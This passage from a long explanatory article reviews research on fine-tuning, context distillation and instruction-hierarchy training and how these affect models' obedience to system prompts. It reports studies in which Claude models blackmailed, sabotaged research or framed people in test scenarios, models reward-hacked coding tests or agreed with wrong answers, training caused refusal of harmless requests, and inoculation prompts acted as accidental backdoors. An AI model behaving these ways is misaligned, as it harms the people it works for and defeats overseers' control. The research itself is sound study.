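| Value weights tuned | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Value weights tuned, with and without examples in the prompt | 0.22 | 0 | 0.05 |

Including worked examples in fine-tuning data may not preserve in-context learning on other tasks. In the experiment in the last row, it helped on the tuned task but made the model slightly worse at learning a different task from examples.

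A test on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct showed the same pattern. The researchers fine-tuned the model to answer humanities questions without examples in the prompt. Tuning all the weights improved those answers but lowered the model's accuracy when the prompt contained seven worked examples. Tuning only the value weights gave a similar improvement without that loss. Adding examples to the training further improved its answers to humanities questions but worsened its answers in science and mathematics.

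This advice is nearly the opposite of Goyal and colleagues' remedy, which was to train the queries and keys and freeze the values. Goyal and colleagues wanted to stop the model from storing more facts that could compete with its context, while Lee, Sohn and Lee wanted to preserve the matching that makes worked examples useful. A company that wants its model to rely on new documents and also learn from examples can't assume that freezing one set of weights will achieve both. Neither study tested system prompts.

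### Losing context or judging it better

The tuned models followed false sentences less often, which Pandere and colleagues regard as better judgement, since a bare claim that Messi plays basketball deserves less trust than a detailed account. On this reading, tuning made the models require more evidence before departing from what they had already learned.

Comparing the sentence with the passage doesn't settle this, because the passages also repeated the false answer three to five times and ended with a question asking for it. The repetition could lead a model to give the false answer as easily as the evidence could.

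Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, varied the wording more systematically. They expressed 3,462 false claims in 19 ways each and analysed the answers of 16 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Tuned models mostly followed the claims no more often than base models, although the tuned Qwen3 8B followed them about 18% more. Larger Llama and Gemma models tended to follow them less than smaller ones.

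Some of the effects of wording look like judgement. Across all the models, a claim was less persuasive if it contained "might" or was only something the speaker's brother believed, and more persuasive if it cited an authority. But claims phrased as if for a small child were also among the most persuasive, which doesn't look like judgement, because a childish tone is no evidence that a claim is true.

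Better judgement also can't explain all the effects of fine-tuning. The hidden sentence in Wang and colleagues' test wasn't false, but fine-tuned models missed it more often. The worked examples in the regression task and the humanities questions were correct, yet full fine-tuning made the models worse at using them. Models also came to rely less on Goyal and colleagues' invented passages, even though these were coherent.

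Even sensible scepticism from a model could cause trouble for a company that supplies new information through the prompt. If a product's price has changed since training, a short sentence giving the new price looks much like the sentence about Messi. Pandere and colleagues suggest elaborating such statements, which would probably help, but the person writing the system prompt may not know which statements contradict what the model learned in training.

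Instructions, unlike factual claims, aren't true or false. A model can reject "Messi plays basketball" because it contradicts what the model learned in training, but it has no such reason to reject "answer only in German". So a model that comes to rely less on false facts in its context hasn't necessarily become harder to steer. The same training run could make it rely less on claims in documents and follow its developer's instructions more reliably.

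Two of Goyal and colleagues' results do concern instructions. In the quotation test, the prompt explicitly asks for the unusual ending, so a model that writes "fonder" has not followed the instruction. And when the researchers instructed Llama 2 to answer only from the context, its answers still drifted back towards what it had already learned. Answering "Kabul" then breaks the instruction, even though it is correct about the real Afghanistan.

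This evidence is limited and comes from a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on public data, without the separate training that developers now use to teach models which instructions take priority. None of the fine-tuning studies described here tested models larger than about 32 billion parameters. The quotations are also an unusually hard case, because the model has to stop partway through a phrase that appeared many times in its training data, whereas most system prompts compete with much weaker habits.

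## Training a prompt into the weights on purpose

In the fine-tuning studies, models came to rely less on their context as a side effect of other training. Developers may also move a prompt's influence into the weights deliberately. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system prompt makes every answer slower and more expensive to produce, and that it may expose sensitive instructions to users. A company that moves its prompt into the weights avoids these problems, but people can't read or edit weights the way they can a prompt.

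### Teacher and student

The usual method is context distillation, which has four steps:

1. The developer makes two copies of a model. The teacher keeps its weights fixed, and the student's weights will change.
2. Both copies receive the same text, but only the teacher also receives the prompt.
3. At each position in the text, both copies assign a probability to every possible next token.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

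After enough texts, the student should answer as if the prompt were there. The loss is

L(θ) = D( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where C is the prompt, X is the text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the student. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

For each possible token x, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the token's probability under P. The result is zero only when P and Q are identical.

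Suppose the prompt is "answer only in French", and the teacher begins its reply with "Bonjour" 90% of the time and "Hello" 10% of the time. A student that begins with "Bonjour" 20% of the time and "Hello" 80% of the time has a divergence of 1.15. If training raises "Bonjour" to 80%, the divergence drops to 0.04.

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their prompt contained 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all. Fine-tuning the model on the conversations themselves would have had a different effect from putting them in the prompt. For example, a model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its context predicts that 64 comes next. Fine-tuning on that list instead teaches the model that such lists are common, without leading it to predict 64 at the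 start of a new text.

In the larger models, distillation reduced toxic output about as much as the prompt did. Human raters preferred the model with the full prompt to the distilled one about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation lost something.

In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) extended the method so that the student can receive a shorter prompt instead of none, and the teacher can reason step by step while the student learns to give only the final answer. They tested an 11-billion-parameter model on ten tasks, scoring how closely its answers matched reference answers. With full instructions and examples, the teacher scored 43.4. The student scored 9.0 before training, when it had no way to know the task, and 34.7 afterwards. Training closed about three-quarters of the gap, and the student read 11 times fewer tokens than the teacher.

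### Learning from the student's own answers

In these early versions, the student learned from text that it hadn't written. Once deployed, it has to continue its own text, and an early mistake can leave it with text unlike any it was trained on. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the student answer questions during training, without the prompt. The teacher, which has the prompt, computes its own probabilities at every position in the student's answer, so training corrects the mistakes the student actually makes.

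The loss averages the divergence over all positions t in the student's answer y:

L(θ) = average over t of D( student(· | x, y before t) ‖ teacher(· | c, x, y before t) )

Here x is the question and c is the prompt. The student now comes first in the divergence, which changes which errors it penalizes most. In this made-up example, the teacher uses two French greetings equally often.

| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
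|---|---|---|---|
| "Bonjour" | 49.5% | 98% | 35% |
| "Salut" | 49.5% | 1% | 35% |
| "Hello" | 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Divergence, teacher first | | 1.59 | 0.31 |
| Divergence, student first | | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Student B has the lower loss when the teacher comes first, because student A almost never uses a greeting that the teacher uses half the time. Putting the student first gives student A the lower loss, because student B often does something the teacher hardly ever does. A company that wants French would prefer student A.

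Ye and colleagues tested this on system prompts for answering medical questions and for recognising harmful content. Another program had already optimised the prompts' wording. The table gives accuracy on 500 test questions for each task.

| Model and task | Original, no prompt | Original, with prompt | Distilled on the teacher's answers | Distilled on the student's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
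| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, medical | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, safety | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, safety | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

Training on the student's own answers worked better than training on the teacher's answers in five of the six cases. It also did less damage to performance on other tasks. When the researchers distilled the safety prompt into a smaller Qwen model, the version trained on its own answers scored about 4 points higher on medical questions than the version trained on the teacher's.

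All the distilled models did better than the original model with its prompt, so they must have learned something besides the prompt's effect. Ye and colleagues attribute a similar gain in their mathematics and game experiments to the extra practice on training problems. The scores therefore show that the distilled models do their tasks well without the prompt, but not how completely they absorbed it.

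The teacher has to stay fixed for this to work well. When the researchers updated the teacher and student together, accuracy on the medical task was 50.0%, compared with 56.8% with a fixed teacher, and training sometimes became unstable.

### Weight changes without a training run

Context distillation needs a new training run for every prompt. Two methods from 2026 avoid this by training a second network, called a hypernetwork, to take a context as input and output a change to the model's weights. Training the hypernetwork takes a lot of compute, but it can then produce the weight change for any new context in a single pass.

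A full set of new weights would be too large to produce this way, so both methods use LoRA, a compact way of writing a weight change:

W′ = W + αBA

W is an existing weight matrix, α is a scaling factor, and B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers, while B and A with a thickness (or rank) of 8 contain only 16,000 together.

In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a hypernetwork with 309 million parameters to change the weights of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The hypernetwork changes only the feed-forward layers, where much of a model's factual knowledge seems to be. On SQuAD, the adapted model answered questions without the passage and reached 82.5% of the original model's score with the passage. Each weight change took less than a second, compared with more than 100 seconds for ordinary context distillation.

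Charakorn and colleagues call safety and alignment prompts "prime candidates" for this treatment, because they normally have to stay in the context throughout deployment. But their experiments mainly concern documents, and storing a document's facts may be quite different from storing a rule about how to behave.

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, CLIK. Its hypernetwork generates the changes to all the layers together, so that the changes can fit each other. On six sets of questions about documents, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with CLIK averaged 30.0 on F1, the measure of overlap, compared with 13.6 for a version of Doc-to-LoRA that the researchers had retrained on the same data. The original model still did much better when it could read the documents, scoring 50.4.

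The loss from moving a document into the weights is larger when the document contradicts common knowledge, for example by placing a famous landmark in another city. The model followed such documents 84.7% of the time when they were in its prompt, but 56.1% of the time when CLIK had put them into its weights and 37.9% when Doc-to-LoRA had. Information that a developer moves into the weights this way may therefore compete less well with what the model already knew.

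The gain in speed also depends on what CLIK is compared with. For a document of 2,048 tokens, the original model took 185 milliseconds to begin an answer, and the model with CLIK took 3.5. But when the server processed the document once and stored the result, the original model took only 3.7 milliseconds. CLIK still needs less memory than this kind of caching, about 40 megabytes per document instead of 288. That matters for a service with thousands of documents, but much less for a company with one system prompt. Such a company would have a stronger reason to distil its prompt if it wanted to keep the text secret, since caching leaves the prompt in the context.

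### When the prompt comes back

Wang and colleagues tested what happens when a model that has absorbed a prompt receives that prompt again. They applied Ye and colleagues' method to 14 combinations of model and task, using student models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The contexts were system prompts for the same medical and safety tasks, advice for playing two puzzle games, and general advice on solving mathematics problems.

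They then tested each student with and without its original context. Besides accuracy, they measured harm, the share of correct answers that became wrong when they restored the context. The table gives eight of the 14 results as percentages. The last column shows harm after training with a remedy called anchoring.

| Student and task | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context | Harm | Harm with anchoring |
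|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 77.1 | 75.0 | 10.8 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 74.8 | 65.3 | 15.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, safety | 73.8 | 77.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, Sokoban | 51.8 | 40.6 | 22.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, FrozenLake | 63.8 | 52.6 | 41.2 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B with a 4B teacher, Sokoban | 51.0 | 32.8 | 35.7 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B with a 4B teacher, FrozenLake | 73.4 | 86.5 | 5.6 | 13.3 |
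| Qwen3 1.7B, mathematics | 61.7 | 61.6 | 15.9 | 14.3 |

In 8 of the 14 combinations, restoring the context lowered accuracy and overturned correct answers. Accuracy fell by 9.5 to 18.2 points in four of these and by about 2 points or less in the other four. In the remaining six, the context still helped or made little difference.

Distilling a system prompt into Llama 3.2 reversed the prompt's effect on medical questions. Before distillation, the prompt raised the model's accuracy from 60.0% to 73.2%. Afterwards, the model scored 74.8% without the prompt and 65.3% with it.

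The harm figures for games and mathematics are probably too high. The models chose their tokens partly at random on these tasks, so some correct answers would have turned wrong on a second attempt even without the context. This would explain how the mathematics student lost 15.9% of its correct answers with almost no change in accuracy. On the medical and safety questions, the models always chose the most probable token, so chance can't explain the changes there.

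The contexts varied in quality. One medical prompt consisted only of "You are a helpful assistant", which gave the student little to absorb. The advice for Sokoban included the moves for one board, which may have misled the student on others. The researchers trained each student only once, so the small differences may not be reliable.

Putting an absorbed prompt back in the context can also help. *Prompt Baking* (Bhargava, 2024) found that this further improved a model's mathematics, coding and instruction following, and describes the effect as amplifying the prompt. Doc-to-LoRA slightly improved answers on two sets of long documents when the model could also read the document. Amplification could also explain some of the harm, though Wang and colleagues didn't test this. Amplifying an instruction to explain its reasoning may help a model with mathematics, but if the instruction is to answer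 briefly, the model may leave out something important.

### Why the loss allows this, and a remedy

The distillation loss compares the student's answers without the prompt to the teacher's answers with it. It doesn't measure the student's answers with the prompt. But the student uses the same weights in both cases, so every change that improves its unprompted answers also alters its prompted ones, and training doesn't correct them if they get worse.

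An obvious remedy is to train the student to match the teacher both with and without the prompt. Wang and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 on the medical task, and accuracy with the prompt fell to about 66% after ten training steps before slowly recovering. They suggest that the student's answers with and without the prompt can each be close to the teacher's without being close to each other. For example, if the teacher uses "Bonjour" and "Salut" equally often, the student might learn to say "Bonjour" without the prompt and "Salut" with it.

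Their own remedy, No-Context Anchoring, compares the student's two kinds of answer directly:

total loss = L(θ) + β × D( fixed[student(· | x)] ‖ student(· | c, x) )

"Fixed" means the algorithm treats the unprompted answer as a constant when it calculates this term. Training then pulls the prompted answer towards the unprompted one, but not the other way round. Without this restriction, most of the benefit disappeared. The constant β sets the strength of the pull and was 0.5 in most experiments. The method needs one extra pass through the model at each training step.

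When the new term is low, restoring the prompt can't change the model's answers much. If the average divergence between whole answers is D, restoring the prompt changes the probability of a correct answer by at most √(D/2) on average. For a D of 0.02, the limit is ten percentage points.

Anchoring reduced harm in 12 of the 14 combinations. Across all 14, harm fell by an average of 7.2 percentage points, and the share of questions that students answered correctly both with and without the context rose by 5.3 points. Much of the reduction in harm came from the games. In the eight combinations with system prompts, harm fell by about 4.9 points on average.

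Anchoring did the most damage on FrozenLake with the larger teacher. Without anchoring, the context still raised the student's win rate from 73.4% to 86.5%. Anchoring lowered the win rate with the context to 70.1%. This follows from the method, which trains the student to gain nothing from the context even if the student hasn't finished absorbing it.

Larger models may need a remedy more. When Wang and colleagues distilled the safety prompt from one 8-billion-parameter teacher into students of three sizes, the process harmed the larger students more. The larger students also wrote longer answers, and the researchers suspect that small differences between prompted and unprompted behaviour build up over a longer text.

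### The same prompt or a different one

Anchoring is meant to make the absorbed prompt redundant, which is harmless as long as the model still follows a different prompt. For a model that has absorbed "answer only in French", the test is again whether it follows "answer only in German".

Neither the distillation loss nor the anchoring term involves the German prompt, so a student that answers it in German and one that answers it in French could have the same loss. Anchoring may even make a loss of steering more likely, because it rewards the model for giving the same answer with or without a system prompt. If that prompt is the same throughout training, the model could learn to ignore just that prompt or system prompts in general. In the one anchored model that Wang and colleagues examined internally, the vectors at every layer were almost the same with and without the absorbed context.

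Their tests with other contexts don't settle the question. In one experiment, a program retrieved similar solved examples for each question about a chemical reaction, so the context was different every time. Anchoring reduced harm from 10.8% to 9.3% and raised the share of questions answered correctly both ways from 77.3% to 79.8%. But each context fitted its question and pointed towards the same kind of answer, and none contained an instruction to behave differently.

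In another experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 with the medical prompt and tested it on the safety task. Ordinary distillation lowered its safety accuracy considerably, both with and without context, but anchoring prevented much of the decline. This suggests that anchoring doesn't damage the model's abilities in general, but it doesn't show that the model would follow a prompt that conflicts with its training.

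None of the context-distillation studies described here trains a system prompt into a model and then gives the model the opposite prompt, but several are similar enough to that test to be informative.

Snell and colleagues taught a model to associate four classification tasks with four numbers. The teacher read the task's instruction, while the student read only the number, which served as its instruction. At first, each task always came with its own kind of text, so the student could identify the task from the text alone. When given the wrong number, it still did the text's usual task correctly 61% of the time, compared with 68% when given the right number. The researchers then trained a student on a mixture in which every task came with every kind of text. When given the wrong number, this student did the task originally paired with the text only 16% of the time, while its accuracy with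 the right number was 70%.

The student had learned to ignore an instruction that was redundant in training, much as Goyal and colleagues' models learned to ignore redundant context. Mixing the data solved the problem by making the instruction necessary. A company distilling the French prompt could try the same by including conversations with other system prompts and training the student to answer them as the original model would.

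Zhong and colleagues incidentally tested whether a model follows a new instruction after a passage has been put into its weights. They asked the same questions with and without an instruction to output only the answer. On ROPES, a reading test, the instruction raised the original model's score from 1.8 to 35.6 even without the passage, because short answers overlap better with the short reference answers. After Doc-to-LoRA had put the passage into the weights, the instruction raised the score only from 3.1 to 12.1. The model's answers contained about 90% of the words in the correct ones, so it had the information but seems to have kept giving long answers despite the instruction.

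The researchers had trained the hypernetworks on long, free-form answers, so the weight changes may have instilled that style of answer along with the facts. But CLIK used the same training data, and with CLIK the instruction raised the score from 4.2 to 49.4. Putting a context into the weights can therefore weaken a model's response to an unrelated instruction, but how much depends heavily on the method.

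Other results are more reassuring. Bhargava reports that models remained sensitive to further prompts after absorbing one. Ye and colleagues tested some of their students on IF-Eval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a required length. A Qwen3 model that had absorbed advice on FrozenLake scored 67.1%, against 67.3% for the original. But these instructions didn't conflict with the advice, so the result shows only that the student could still follow instructions in general. It doesn't show whether the student would follow an instruction that contradicted what it had absorbed.

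*Open Character Training* (2025) comes closest to testing an opposite prompt. It gave models personas, either through a system prompt or through training that included distillation, and then instructed them to break character. The models with a system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. The trained models kept more of their persona, which the paper describes as robustness. This would help a company protect its chatbot's character from users, but it would also make that character harder for the company to change later with a prompt.

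### Training on written principles

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in 2024 for its reasoning models, closely resembles context distillation. A model answered requests with the relevant safety policy in its prompt and reasoned about what the policy required. OpenAI then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it would recall and apply the policy without needing it in the prompt. Developers also train models on general principles, which should apply in situations that no specific rule covers.

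In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give evidence on how far such training carries over. They tested Anthropic's models in fictional scenarios where the AI could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%.

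The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions in the system prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. They removed those instructions before training, as in context distillation. The AI behaved well in both sets of responses, but the new ones contained more reasoning about ethics. Training on the best set reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

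A quite different dataset consisted of conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations had the same effect as about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and they also improved the model's behaviour in a broader automated assessment. Having Claude rewrite each response with the relevant part of its constitution in view was the most important step. Without it, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

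Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, though none of the stories was about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of constitutional training lasted through later reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers.

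This is much broader than learning to answer in French, but the trained principles still depended partly on context. In one scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they believe. A principle in the weights may therefore have less effect when the prompt gives the model another identity.

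In one variant, the researchers took responses in which the AI behaved well, put a prompt before them telling it to "stop at nothing" to achieve its goals, and kept that prompt there during training. According to Kutasov and colleagues, this reduced misbehaviour more, because the model learned to behave well even under a prompt that encourages it to misbehave. Here the developer wants the prompt to have no effect on the model's behaviour.

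The difficulty is limiting that indifference to the right instructions. These experiments measure whether a model follows its trained principles in new situations, not whether it would follow a revised version of them in its prompt, so a developer who wants to change a rule by editing a prompt would need to test that separately. Further training can replace an old rule. When Snell and colleagues shuffled which number went with which of their four tasks and distilled again with mixed data, the student learned the new pairing.

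## How durable steering by system prompt is

There is a reasonable argument that models will keep following their system prompts however long developers train them. It has three premises:

1. Training preserves the use of context when the context varies and predicts the right answer.
2. System prompts vary from one deployment to the next.
3. Developers train models to obey system prompts.

If all three hold, a model can't do well in training by memorising one set of instructions, so it should keep reading whatever instructions it gets.

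Experiments with small networks give the premise about training decent support. Ku and colleagues' networks followed the prompt when it was reliable and the task kept changing. Snell and colleagues' student model stopped ignoring its instruction once the training data made the instruction necessary. The theories of why memorised answers take over also imply that this shouldn't happen when only the context can supply the answer.

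The variety of deployed prompts can help preserve a model's obedience to them only if it also appears in training, because the model's weights don't change while people use it. Training often lacks that variety. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that developers routinely fine-tune models under one fixed context, such as a generic system prompt. A company that fine-tunes its own chatbot will probably use a single prompt too.

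Training prompts can also vary in some respects but not others. Ten thousand prompts might name different companies, products and languages, yet all assume a polite tone and a refusal to help with crimes. The model has to read the prompt to determine which language to use, but it can learn the tone and the refusals as fixed habits without increasing its loss, so these rules are the most likely to be absorbed. A company that wants the usual tone won't notice. Steering is harder for a company that wants the opposite of a default if training rarely or never included that reversal.

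### Prompts that reverse a default

Model developers use system prompts to counter trained habits. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes a line in the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 telling the model to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Users had complained about how often these words appeared. Anthropic presumably expects the instruction to work, but its presence in the prompt doesn't show how well it does.

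Zhao and colleagues did measure a reversal, using a much more serious default behavior. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to accept harmful requests, with no system prompt during training. They then tested the original and fine-tuned models with a prompt to refuse such requests and with a prompt to accept them. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model accepted.

| Model | No system prompt | Told to refuse | Told to accept |
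|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |
| Fine-tuned to accept | 100% | 26.2% | 100% |

In both models, the opposing prompt shifted behavior about three-quarters of the way from the default to the reverse. So the fine-tuned model still responded to its system prompt, but the prompt no longer fully controlled it. A 26% failure rate might be acceptable for a rule about tone, but it is terrible for a rule against helping with crimes.

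This result comes from one small model and one pair of prompts. The original model's resistance is also partly intentional, since developers don't want a system prompt to be able to switch off every safeguard. Anthropic tests its models for susceptibility to harmful system prompts, and counted it as a minor regression when Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible than Sonnet 4.6. When a prompt fails to reverse a default, an outside observer therefore can't tell from the failure alone whether the limit was deliberate or accidental.

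### Training models to rank instructions

The third premise, that developers train models to obey, is correct, and the training has become more demanding. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on some conversations whose instructions agreed and others whose instructions conflicted.

For instructions that agree, they used a method they called context synthesis. They split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, put some in the system message and some in the user's, and trained the model to produce the answer it would have given to the whole request. For instructions that conflict, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one, which they called context ignorance. They produced some of these answers through context distillation, in which they added a temporary system message instructing the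 model to treat any instructions in the user's text as data, then removed that message before training.

The model's defence against users extracting the system message improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. It also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

That side effect is hard to avoid, because refusing everything is an easy way to never break a rule. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, tried to close this shortcut. They state the ranking as a procedure. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and go through the roles in order: system, developer, user, tool. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that role i would accept, then

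Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that leaves at least one response, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

If the system message requires French and the user asks for a short answer, the model should give a short answer in French. If the user asks for German, no answer can satisfy both instructions, so the model should follow the system message and answer in French.

The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini on this with reinforcement learning. The tasks were simple, such as including the word "kiwi" or keeping a PIN secret, so that a short program could check the result. A second model wrote the conflicting messages, tested them on GPT-5-Mini at its current stage of training, and revised them until they were hard to resist. Some tasks contained harmless requests that only looked forbidden, and refusing those counted as failure.

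After training, GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-ranking instruction 94.1% of the time on average across 16 benchmarks, up from 84.1%. In one test of conflicts between system and user instructions, the rate rose from 84% to 95%, but in conflicts between system and developer instructions it stayed at 86%. The trained model was slightly worse in ordinary conversation, winning 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 71%.

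This kind of training comes close to meeting the conditions in the first premise, because the rules change from one example to the next and the reward depends on reading them. The weights store a general habit of following whatever instructions are in the higher-ranking message. But a customer who later fine-tunes the developer's model could weaken that habit, and Guo and colleagues didn't test this.

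### How well current models obey

The best models now do very well on tests of this kind. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of automated attempts by a user to override higher-ranking instructions. OpenAI trains the model against an automated attacker of the same family, so this score is better evidence about deliberate attacks than about ordinary conflicts between instructions.

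For ordinary conflicts, *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) compared 32 model configurations on 499 cases where the user asks for something the system prompt rules out. The table's first column gives the overall rate of obeying the system prompt, averaged over types of rule. The other two columns cover only direct requests to break a rule, first when the system prompt states the rule plainly and then when it adds clauses, such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule.

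| Model | All conflicts | Plain rule | Strengthened rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 91.9% | 98.8% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 80.1% | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 70.1% | 88.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 33.1% | 70.6% |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6% | 78.3% | 93.2% |

Better wording recovered much of the lost obedience, so these models could still follow a system prompt. A more demanding prompt that also dictated the exact refusal to give did worse on average, with a mean pass rate of 85.0%, but to pass, a model then had to both keep the rule and give that refusal.

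Smaller and older open models do far worse. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* tested Llama 3.1 70B on conflicting instructions from the system prompt and the user, such as to answer in English and to answer in French. The model followed the system prompt in only 4% to 18% of cases, depending on how the researchers phrased the task. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to one phrasing raised the rate from 4.9% to 31.7%.

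A low score could mean only that the system's rule is harder for the model to follow than the user's. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) controls for this by also putting both rules in the user's message, then checking whether moving one of them to the system prompt makes the model follow it more. Across 41 conflicts over language, format, tone and so on, it did in three of eight models. The effect, measured as a difference in rates, was largest in Gemma 4 31B (+0.45). In two Llama models it was −0.29 and −0.26, so they followed a rule less when it was in the system prompt, where text has no authority unless the model has been trained to give it some.

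All of these tests set the system prompt against a user, and none was designed to set it against a habit in the weights. A model could always rank the system prompt above the user and still return to its default tone when the user expresses no preference about tone. A result from McCauley and colleagues may be relevant here. The models kept to a permitted topic in 97.1% of cases and respected a ban on one particular tool in 89.5%, but respected a ban on all tools in only 53.2%. Developers train models heavily to use the tools they have, so training may rarely include total bans. This explanation is a guess, since the benchmark doesn't measure what the models do by default.

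### Habits that leak from one prompt to another

A habit trained under one system prompt can appear under a quite different one. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces this partly to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the company unknowingly gave high rewards to such metaphors. The habit then appeared outside that personality. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that the system prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, contained two instructions not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

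Zhao and colleagues studied what determines how far a habit spreads. They took two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, and taught them four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users' wrong answers, and reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. They taught each behaviour under 15 different system prompts, one at a time, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. For each they calculated

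narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

leaving out any prompt that asked for the behaviour. When they trained Qwen under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, a narrowness of 16.6 points. Reward hacking had no narrowness at all, with rates of 69.0% and 69.5%. That is bad luck for developers, who use this sort of prompt all the time. Under more unusual prompts, such as one for a playful mentor, the goblins mostly stayed where they had been taught.

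To explain this, the researchers propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without other instructions, and that this persona influences its behaviour under every other prompt. If so, training under a prompt close to the default changes the shared part and the new habit spreads, while training under a distant prompt changes something more local. They measured closeness before any fine-tuning, by averaging the model's internal vectors over 10,000 web texts with each prompt in front and comparing the averages with those for the default. Habits trained under more distant prompts stayed narrower, and the correlation between distance and narrowness averaged 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama.

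They also tested whether habits spread further when the prompt they are learned under is closer to the default. They first trained the model to respond to web text under the playful-mentor prompt exactly as it would without that prompt, then taught it reward hacking under the same prompt. Narrowness dropped from 18.5 points to about zero, and it dropped in all nine combinations of prompt and behaviour they tried.

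This is better evidence than a correlation, but it has a simpler explanation. Training a model to give the same answers with and without a prompt teaches it to ignore that prompt. If the model no longer distinguishes the playful mentor from the default, anything it learns under one will appear under the other, whether or not personas exist. On either explanation, a system prompt that makes no difference during one stage of training gives less control over what the model learns in the next.

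### Keeping a behaviour tied to its prompt

Inoculation prompting is an attempt to use narrowness on purpose. When useful training data also demonstrate an unwanted behaviour, developers can add a prompt that asks for that behaviour, train on the data, and leave the prompt out when they deploy the model. Tan and colleagues' experiment with Spanish and French answers used this method.

A separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers and colleagues (2025), applies the idea to misbehaviour. If the example solutions in a coding dataset cheat by handling only the given test case, the added prompt tells the model to write code that cheats in this way. Training then puts less pressure on the model to learn to cheat without being asked. Before training, the researchers test possible prompts on the model and choose the one that best elicits the behaviour.

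Tan and colleagues' explanation was that the prompt makes the behaviour less surprising. Another explanation, from the persona account, is that a prompt asking for cheating is far from the default assistant. Surprise can't be the whole explanation, because the playful-mentor prompt kept goblins from spreading beyond it even though, judging by its name, it didn't ask for them. Both explanations could be partly right.

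Inoculation ties the behaviour to a trigger rather than removing it. Prompts that only resemble the inoculation prompt may also set the behaviour off, which amounts to an accidental backdoor. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes giving the inoculation prompt only to the examples that show the unwanted trait. The clean examples get a mixture of neutral prompts, irrelevant statements, requests for the opposite behaviour, and direct negations of the inoculation prompt, so the model has to learn which prompt goes with the trait. According to the paper, this narrows the triggers and preserves the traits the developer wants. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tries to solve the same problem by replacing the prompt with an adapter, a small set of added weights.

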